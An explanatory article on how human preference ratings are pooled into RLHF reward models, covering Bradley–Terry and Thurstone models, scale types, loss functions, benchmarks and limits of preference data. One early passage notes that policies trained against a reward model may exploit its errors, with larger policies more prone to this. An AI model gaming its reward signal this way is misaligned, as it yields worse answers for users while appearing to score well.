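# Pooling human preference ratings into reward models: what the scores mean

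## What is a reward model, and what do raters supply?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI language model's response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people like the response. To build one, developers pay people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to compare or score responses, and then fit the reward model so that its numbers match those judgments as closely as possible. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

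Developers turned to human preferences because many of the qualities people want in a response are hard to write down as a rule. Code can check a sum, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues observe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that an engaging story depends on creativity, pace and plot, none of which is easy to verify. People can still tell which of two stories they prefer, and they find that far easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this difference in difficulty as a core reason why preference data works so well.

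A reward model might score one response 3.1 and another 2.4. Whether that difference measures how much better the first response is depends on what the raters supplied and how training uses it.

### One prompt, two responses

A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses one comparison to illustrate the whole procedure. It comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa held the office as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison does not include the reason, which might have been the answer's accuracy, its caveat or just that it was fuller. The preferred response may also be a bad one, since,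 as Lambert points out, raters sometimes choose between two wrong responses.

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned, by imitating written examples, to answer questions rather than just continue text. To make the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that produces one number, the score. They then train the whole model to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 3 therefore fit the South African comparison as well as scores of 105 and 103.

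In the last step the reward model takes the rater's place. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses to a fresh stream of prompts, and training searches for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

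Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a collection $D$, and $y$ is a response. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible response a probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the inner one over the responses the policy might give to one prompt and the outer one over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point: it is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to where it began and a small one lets it chase the score. (Some authors put $1/\beta$ in this place, which reverses the reading.)

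The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and a policy trained to score well may learn to exploit its errors before it learns to give better answers. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes larger and more capable policies as increasingly prone to exploiting the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy.

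If training could reach the exact optimum, the trained policy's probability for a response would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Suppose the two answers about South Africa were the only ones possible, the starting model gave each of them half the time, and the better one scored two points more. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy would give the better answer 88% of the time. Halving $\beta$ would raise this to 98%. With $\beta$ back at 1, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 0.2 would lower it to 55%, even though the same answer still scores higher, because the policy depends on the size of the gap.

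### Forms of judgment

Raters mostly report which response is better, not how much better it is. In a forced choice, the format that records the least, they only pick the better of two responses. For example, in Anthropic's early work on Claude in 2022, raters conversed with the model and had to choose between two answers. They marked their choice on an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. But the developers used only which answer had won to fit the reward model. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone still does this in practice.

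Other developers keep the strength of each preference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2025, raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but raters could mark a pair as having no valid response. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that were closest together and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs with a rounded average of zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not train reward models on them.

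A rater can also rank several responses at once. OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and gave labelers pages of instructions on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Developers often split a ranking into pairs before fitting the reward model, so a ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons.

In the last common format, raters score each response individually instead of comparing responses. For HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset also from NVIDIA, raters gave each response a mark from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset remains in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists it, at about 10,000 examples, among the sources of the 82,000 preference pairs used to train its reward model.

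The marks from 0 to 4 and the labels from −3 to +3 reach the developer as numbers, but whether arithmetic on them means anything depends on the kind of scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

We can classify a scale by which changes to its numbers leave their meaning intact. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order also preserves the meaning. For example, someone who records days as cold, mild or hot can code them as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 50 without adding or losing information.

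Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. The only permissible changes are to multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, $s \mapsto as+b$ with $a>0$. Converting to Fahrenheit does this with $a=1.8$ and $b=32$. A rise from 10 to 20 °C equals a rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86 °F. Conversion does change the ratios of the temperatures themselves. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50.

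A ratio scale also has a fixed zero, so the only change allowed is multiplying by a positive constant. Temperature in kelvins, which is measured from absolute zero, is an example. On that scale, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C, and any other unit that starts from absolute zero gives the same percentage.

Comparing average scores requires at least an interval scale. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 2, while a policy that gives the worst response half the time and the best response the other half averages 1.5. If the top score is 5 instead of 3, the order of the responses is the same, but the second policy averages 2.5 and comes out ahead. If the scores are only ordinal, both sets of numbers are equally correct, so there is no fact about which policy is better on average. On an interval scale, the scores can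 change only by $s \mapsto as+b$ with $a>0$, which turns every average $m$ into $am+b$ and preserves the ranking of the policies. Adding scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, also requires knowing how large their units are relative to each other, because the total depends on those sizes.

The RLHF objective averages scores over responses and prompts, then subtracts a penalty weighted by $\beta$. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, and multiplying every score by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. Any other change to the scores changes the optimal policy, even if every response keeps its rank. Training therefore treats the scores as interval measurements, whatever the raters intended.

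Some of the averaging happens before a reward model exists. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, labels of 1, 1 and 3 average to 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset then records the second response as "better", even though two raters called it slightly better and one called it much better. That is a reasonable summary if the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better", but the labels alone don't show whether it is.

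### Where developers use preference scores now

Human preference was once the main signal at this stage of training, but developers now use other signals too. For some tasks, a program computes the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. A model can also judge responses against written principles, each a sentence stating what a good response does.

NVIDIA documents the mixture in most detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, public votes on Arena (a website where users compare anonymous models) and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that collection. Its reward model is generative, meaning that it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring each for helpfulness and ranking the pair. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), the judging model can also take written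 principles. It scores the pair on each principle and then overall, and only the overall scores are used to train the policy.

By October the training recipe had changed again. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a single reinforcement learning run scores each response with either a checking program or a reward model, depending on the task. A competitive-programming solution scores 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA also trains an "alignment teacher", a version of the model specialized in chat, and uses it as one of several teachers for the final model. This teacher is trained mainly by RLHF, with newly collected preference data. For its training, the developers replaced the judge's overall score with the mean of its scores on the separate criteria, so a point on one criterion counts as much as a point on any other.

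Closed developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, and that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a document of written principles. Human preferences are therefore still used, but these statements don't show whether a reward model pools them. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", even though academic work finds that AI-generated preferences perform comparably. The balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is not public.

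### Four comparisons

The question of whether scores are comparable combines four questions, and good evidence on one may be no evidence on the others.

Reward model scores are easiest to interpret when comparing two responses to the same prompt, because raters made that comparison directly. Even then, each forced choice shows only which response the rater preferred. The size of the gap between the scores has to be inferred from many choices, using an assumption about how the gap affects which response raters choose.

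Scores are harder to compare between prompts. Raters did not compare the answer about South Africa with a poem about a goldfish written for another prompt, and the scores would fit their judgments equally well if a constant were added to every score for one prompt. The training objective still averages scores over both prompts.

One rater's "much better" may not express as strong a preference as another's. Wang and colleagues saw a possible example of this in their dataset. Labels clustered near −2 and +2 in the parts that the vendor Scale AI staffed, but near zero in the multilingual part, which a vendor named Translated staffed. Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger ratings, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right.

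A reward model's scores may depend on whose judgments it was trained on. Halpern and colleagues note that the model has to generalize from the responses, prompts and raters in its data to new responses, new prompts and a wider public. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part in HelpSteer3-Preference, but just over half of the data came from the science, coding and multilingual parts, which were open only to raters with a relevant degree, work experience in software engineering or fluency in the language, respectively. Another population might have produced different scores for the same prompts and responses, or the same scores for different reasons.

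## How do many judgments become one number?

If every rater always preferred response A to B and B to C, their judgments would determine the order of the three responses but not the distances between them. The distances come from inconsistency in the judgments. If raters prefer A to B nine times in ten but B to C only six times in ten, it is natural to place A further from B than B is from C. How much further depends on an assumption about where the inconsistency comes from, and most reward models use one that is about a century old.

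### Scores plus noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. Call the strength of the impression $b_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, which stays fixed, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. A person comparing two items prefers whichever makes the stronger impression on that occasion. Item $i$ therefore beats item $j$ unless the noise overturns the difference between their scores:

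$$P(i\succ j)=P(\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i< r_i-r_j)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the difference in scores and the distribution of the noise. Choosing that distribution therefore determines the link function, the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen.

Thurstone chose the Gaussian bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model follows from a lopsided relative of it, the Gumbel distribution, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Write $w_i=e^{r_i}$ for the item's strength. Under Gumbel noise, the chance that item $i$'s impression is no stronger than $x$ is $\exp(-w_i e^{-x})$. For $i$ to win, its impression must land at some $x$ while $j$'s lands below it. Adding up over every possible $x$ gives

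$$P(i\succ j)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-w_j e^{-x}}\; w_i e^{-x} e^{-w_i e^{-x}}\,dx=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(w_i+w_j)\,e^{-x}e^{-(w_i+w_j)e^{-x}}\,dx$$

The last integral covers the whole of another Gumbel distribution, so it equals 1. That leaves

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Each choice of noise has a psychological explanation. The noise is close to Gaussian if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often close to Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. But the formula doesn't depend on a particular explanation. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to derive it, including one in which the impressions follow exponential distributions with averages $w_i$. In that derivation the average impression is $e^{r_i}$ instead of $r_i$, yet the win rates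 are identical, which is one reason to be careful about reading gaps in $r$ as gaps in value.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them.

### Three responses on one scale

Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds equal $e^{r_i-r_j}$, so each gap in score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If C scores 0, then B scores 1.10 and A scores 2.20. Even if nobody has compared A and C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A 90% of the time, because the odds multiply to 9 to 1 (3 × 3).

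Thurstone's Gaussian version predicts 91%. The two models usually fit data about equally well, but their predictions diverge when one response is much stronger than the other. In a chain of six responses, each preferred to the next 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives the last a 1 in 244 chance of beating the first, and the Gaussian model gives it about 1 in 2,700.

Adding 100 to all three scores would change none of these predictions, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. They don't determine the unit either. The gap is 1.10 only because the derivation gave the noise a particular spread. Chess ratings use the same curve but make tenfold odds worth 400 points, so there the gap would be 191. Because the unit is tied to the noise, the gap can change even when the responses don't. If clearer instructions halved the noise in raters' judgments, raters would prefer A to B 90% of the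 time, and the fitted gap would double to 2.20. In RLHF this would have the same effect as halving $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Bradley–Terry also gives every item the same amount of noise, which Thurstone's law does not require. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another 1927 paper, Thurstone considered three specimens, A, B and C, where B's noise was 1.5 times as wide as A's, and C's was 1.5 times as wide as B's. Judges would prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but a Bradley–Terry fit would make the two gaps equal.

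In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but stressed that it can be checked for internal consistency. One check is whether A beats C 90% of the time, as predicted. If raters prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

### Fitting the scores

Developers then settle for the scores that make the observed judgments as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. For each pair, the model gives a probability to the choice the rater actually made. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole dataset gives the likelihood, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms:

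$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the rater chose for prompt $x$, and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to this logistic loss. The contribution falls to 0.29 if the chosen response scores 1.10 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 1.39 if it scores 1.10 lower.

A 75% win rate gives a gap of 1.10 because the slope of the loss is zero there. Each judgment pushes the gap towards its own outcome, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome. At a gap of 1.10, each of 75 wins pushes the gap up with a force of 0.25, and each of 25 losses pushes it down with a force of 0.75, so both sides total 18.75 and the fit stops.

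In the inconsistent case, raters compare each pair 100 times and A beats C in only 80 of them. The best fit puts both neighboring gaps at 0.86, which predicts win rates of 70%, 70% and 85%, while the actual rates were 75%, 75% and 80%. The fit still matches every item's total wins. For example, A won 155 of its 200 comparisons, and its predicted wins also add up to 155. Once we know which pairs the raters compared and how often, the fit depends only on the number of wins per item, which is why the model is closely related to the Borda score.

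If a response never loses, raising its score always lowers the loss, so its best score is infinite. The best-fitting scores are finite only if, however we split the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. A common remedy is to penalize large scores. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a squared penalty guarantees exactly one solution, with scores that average zero, and that one stray judgment can shift the scores only by a limited amount. The paper's method also accepts graded comparisons, and the website Tournesol uses it to score videos that its contributors compare.

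### When a neural network replaces the table

The fit so far produces a table with one score per item, as on the Arena leaderboard, and each item needs many comparisons. For Arena, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite a count of 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward modeling the items are individual responses, and raters typically compare each one only once, with a single alternative. That gives about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. If we fitted a table to these comparisons, every winner's score would grow without bound, and a new response would have no score.

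A reward model avoids this by computing the score from the text. By 1973, statisticians were similarly computing an item's score as a weighted sum of its features, which lets an analyst rate a sports team before it has played. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but the loss is the same.

The size of a gap now depends on which distinctions the network has learned, as well as on the raters. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a concise answer and a padded one, and one rater judges each pair. The concise answer wins 750 times. If concision is the only relevant difference the network has learned to detect, the best fit gives every concise answer a lead of 1.10. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the 75% is now a share of different pairs rather than of repeated judgments on one pair. With one judgment per pair, we can't tell whether raters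 would favor the concise answer 75% of the time on every prompt, or always on half of the prompts and half the time on the rest. In the second case, a network that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would predict a large gap for one kind and no gap for the other.

The gap between two responses' scores also depends on when training stops. A large network that goes through the data many times can memorize which response won each comparison. A memorized pair behaves like a table entry with one win and no losses, so its gap keeps growing as training continues. According to Lambert, most developers go through the data only once to avoid this overfitting.

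Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a network can still recover the true gaps between scores if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true score varies smoothly with the network's input. Their guarantee is weakest for pairs where one response almost always wins, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. At a win rate of 99%, a small error in the predicted probability produces an error in the gap about 25 times as large as the same error would at 50%.

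A reward model can score the worse response far above the better one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 data and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The model scored the worse response higher in 433 pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Taken literally, a 20-point gap means the lower-scored response has about a 2 in a billion chance of being preferred.

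### When the order is enough

Wrong gaps between scores do no harm for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often needs only to rank responses correctly, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true score would serve. They give contextual bandits and sampling-based optimization as examples. In a contextual bandit, a system picks one action for each situation it meets. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a form of sampling-based optimization, the language model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Replacing every score $r$ by $r^3$ would change the gaps but not which response scores highest.

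If only the order of responses matters, a simpler method may be enough. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a response wins, looking at each response separately, and used its output as the score. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training in over 12,000 runs, mostly by checking the quality of the response each method picked as the best of 500. The classifiers generally did better, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from an existing reward model rather than from humans, with noise that followed the logistic curve, so Bradley–Terry did worse in many conditions even though its assumption about noise was true. It is an open question whether the same holds for human raters, whose errors may not follow that curve.

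The argument doesn't carry over to the RLHF objective, where cubing the scores would change the optimal policy.

### Marks and strengths of preference

The logistic loss uses only the winner of each comparison. Developers who have asked raters for more than that can use several other losses.

Regression trains the network on marks for individual responses. It minimizes $(r(x,y)-s)^2$, where $s$ is the rater's mark, so the network's score estimates the average mark that raters would give. The rating scale sets the score's zero and unit. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. However, squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, even if raters do not.

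Other losses modify Bradley–Terry to include the strength of a preference, $m$, which might be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- **Margin:** $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$. The chosen response has to lead by $m$ points before the loss drops to the level that a tie has in the ordinary version. Meta introduced this loss for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, because, Lambert writes, the gains shrank as the models grew.
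- **Scaled:** $-m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$. A strong preference counts as several weak ones.
- **Soft label:** the developer converts each label into a probability, such as 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "significantly better", and the network learns to match it.

Each of these methods assigns a number to a verbal rating such as "slightly better". Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, raters find the concise answer slightly better 75 times and the padded answer much better 25 times. Ordinary Bradley–Terry gives the concise answer a lead of 1.10 points. The scaled loss weights "slightly better" by 1 and "much better" by 3, so the two answers tie (75 × 1 = 25 × 3). With soft labels, a developer who equates "slightly better" with 75% fixes its value in advance at 1.10 points, and equating "significantly better" with 95% fixes that rating at 2.94.

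### Regression and Bradley–Terry on the same data

For years nobody could say whether marks or comparisons made better reward models, because the available datasets had different prompts and responses as well as different labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed that obstacle. Their results date from October 2024. Raters first gave two responses to the same prompt HelpSteer2's marks for five attributes, and then compared them. The team collected and filtered the comparisons much as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. It discarded 10% of the pairs for disagreement, and then the 22% whose average strength rounded to zero, which left 7,118. (Dropping the near-ties also removes many of the close choices from which a Bradley–Terry fit would learn that a gap is small.)

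The comparisons picked up differences that the marks missed. Among pairs with equal marks for helpfulness, 45.5% still had a consistent winner. The team then trained every reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested it on RewardBench:

| Training method | What it uses | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | Marks | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness | Marks | 93.0 |
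| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | Winner | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | Winner and strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | Winner and strength | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression | Marks, winner and strength | 93.7 |

Exaggerating the change in the network's weights between the regression model and the combined model raised the score to 94.1, then the highest on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little, as long as training makes full use of preference strength. The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of around half a point on a test of this size, which supports the claim about format. The evidence for the claim about preference strength is weaker, since the margin loss also uses strength and gained nothing. When Afsharrad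 and colleagues trained three smaller language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

RewardBench has become less reliable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves it out of one of its two overall averages because some of its test material is known to have leaked into training data. The paper also reports results on PPE, a newer benchmark that has a part based on human preferences, where guessing would score about 50%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench but 56.6% on that part of PPE. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression model, scores 92.0% and 59.3%. The best score on that part of PPE is 68.3%, from a Bradley–Terry model by DeepSeek that scored only 81.7% on RewardBench. A lead of a point or two on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that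 one training method is better than another. Both benchmarks also check only whether the better response scores higher, not how much higher.

The two kinds of score differ in how they can be used. Wang and colleagues found that the regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, so a developer can keep every response that scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 3. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which can be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

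### The ordinal-response models of 2026

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to use graded judgments without fixing in advance how much each grade counts. Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. Like Thurstone, they assume that a rater perceives the gap between two responses with some noise. The rater's label depends on where this noisy gap falls among a series of thresholds, and training estimates the thresholds along with the scores.

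For example, suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. If the true gap is 1.10, the model predicts "much better" for 13% of judgments, "better" for 27%, "slightly better" for 24% and a tie for 19%. The other 17% favor the other response. The labels no longer have to be evenly spaced. Here the band for "better" is 1.5 points wide, while the band for "slightly better" is 1 point wide. The unit still comes from the assumed noise, as in Bradley–Terry.

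The version with mirror-image thresholds had the highest overall score in 7 of 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. It was much better than the alternatives at predicting the labels themselves. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it got the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best figures for reward models trained with the margin, scaled or soft-label loss and given thresholds afterwards were 16.1% and 48.7%. The thresholds also adjust to labeling habits, so accuracy on RewardBench barely changed when the team shifted every label by one step.

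The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, and its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8. Some of the difference in average error may arise because the ordinal model's scores are on a smaller scale. When the model classifies its training data perfectly, scaling up all scores and thresholds together can lower the loss indefinitely, so the team added a penalty on large thresholds, which also limits the scores.

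*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a network to give each response a probability for every whole number from 1 to 9, instead of a single score. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a number drawn from its distribution is higher than a number drawn from the other's. The final score is the distribution's average. A continuous version of this model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the distributions are Gumbel curves of fixed shape. A distribution can also have two peaks, which could represent raters who disagree. In a test with the same 32-billion-parameter language model, switching to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

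Pairwise comparisons alone can't make a scale from 1 to 9 an absolute scale of quality, because training on them pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even when both are good. The developers therefore added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses, and trained the network to score these responses 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. On RewardBench, this halved the calibration error, the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

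## Do equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in value?

A gap of 1.10 points means the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time. More judgments can confirm or refute this prediction. RLHF also assumes that score gaps measure differences in value, so that a gap of 2.20 points is twice as large an improvement as a gap of 1.10. A model could predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about how much better one response is than another.

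*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model would give the two pairs about the same gap in score, even though correcting the medical advice is a much larger improvement.

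A win rate of 99% gives a gap of 4.60, and a win rate of 99.99% gives 9.21. A tiny difference in win rates could therefore reflect a large difference in value between the medical correction and the spelling correction. But measuring it would take tens of thousands of judgments of each pair, and the medical correction might not even have the higher win rate. Spelling errors are easy to see, while noticing bad medical advice takes some knowledge. If 30% of raters miss the medical error and choose at random, the correct advice wins only 85% of the time. Its lead is then 1.73 points, well under half the lead for correct spelling at 99%.

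### What the choice of curve does to the gaps

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the link function. Under the logistic curve, win rates of 75% and 99% give gaps of 1.10 and 4.60, a ratio of about 4.2. Under Thurstone's normal curve, they give 0.67 and 2.33, a ratio of about 3.5. Both scales have arbitrary units, but if the gaps measured differences in value, their ratio should not depend on which curve is used.

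The choice of curve can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy gives a better answer to a single prompt, with a win rate of 99%, and a rival gives better answers to four other prompts, each with a win rate of 75%. If we count the score gap for a 75% win rate as one unit, then from the same rater choices the logistic curve puts the first policy ahead by 4.2 to 4, while the normal curve puts the rival ahead by 4 to 3.4.

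Comparison data can be used to distinguish the two curves, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the previous section's example of three responses, the curves' predictions for A against C differ by only about one percentage point. Each of the three pairs would need roughly 5,000 judgments for that difference to be twice its standard error. Comparisons between very unequal responses distinguish the curves more easily. In the chain of six responses, the lowest-scored response should beat the highest-scored one about four times in 1,000 comparisons under the logistic curve, and less than once under the normal curve.

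Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, turn this idea into a formal test. They find the scores that fit best under a given curve and measure how far the win rates depart from the curve's predictions. When raters compare every pair of $n$ items $k$ times, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so halving it takes four times as many judgments per pair. The test needs comparisons that overlap, because any curve can reproduce the win rate of an isolated pair. Preference datasets typically have few overlapping comparisons.

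Another option is to estimate the curve instead of assuming it. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does this by allowing the link to be any curve that never falls. It may seem that so much freedom would leave the gaps undetermined, but Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that rich enough comparisons can determine them. Suppose two sets of scores, each with its own curve, predict exactly the same win rates. Then every gap $u$ on one scale must correspond to a gap $m(u)$ on the other, where $m$ is increasing. Take three responses to one prompt, with a gap of $u$ between the first two and $v$ between the last two. Since gaps add up on both scales,

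$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all $u$ and $v$ are $m(u)=au$ with $a>0$, so the two scales can differ only in their unit and in a constant for each prompt. The argument holds only if there are triples of responses with gaps of many sizes and raters compare all three pairs in each triple.

Kallus assumes that the chance of choosing a response depends only on how much more it is worth than the alternative, and that the same curve relates the two for every prompt. If choice probability rises with the difference in utility, economists call the utility scale a strong utility representation. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, credits Gérard Debreu with publishing conditions in 1958 that guarantee such a scale exists. Some consequences of having such a scale can be tested without choosing a curve. For instance, if A beats B at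 least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D.

Choices can pass all these tests even when equal gaps in score don't mean equal gaps in value. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider raters who choose each response with a probability equal to its value divided by the total value of the pair. The better response then wins 75% of the time whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03. Bradley–Terry fits such choices perfectly, with scores equal to the logarithm of value, and gives both pairs a gap of 1.10, although the gap in value is 0.6 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because multiplying all the values for one prompt by the same number leaves every win rate unchanged.

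### The impossibility theorem

Gaps in score matter because training a language model involves trade-offs. If the model could give the best possible response to every prompt, developers would only need to know which response that was. But the network has limited capacity, and the penalty in the objective keeps it near its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a training run on preference data. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

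Whitfill and Slocum prove that knowing only which response wins each comparison isn't enough to determine which trade-offs a developer should make. In their theorem, the developer has preferences between whole policies, but the data contain only the developer's preferred response from each pair. However many pairs the data include, no training method can guarantee to select the developer's favorite policy from every feasible set, whatever the developer's preferences are.

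The proof uses only two policies and two prompts. Policy 1 gives the better response to a medical question, policy 2 gives the better response to a proofreading request, and they behave identically otherwise. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers policy 1, while the other cares more about the proofreading and prefers policy 2. They agree on every pair of responses, so they produce identical datasets. A training method has to select the same policy for both, so it gives one of them the wrong policy.

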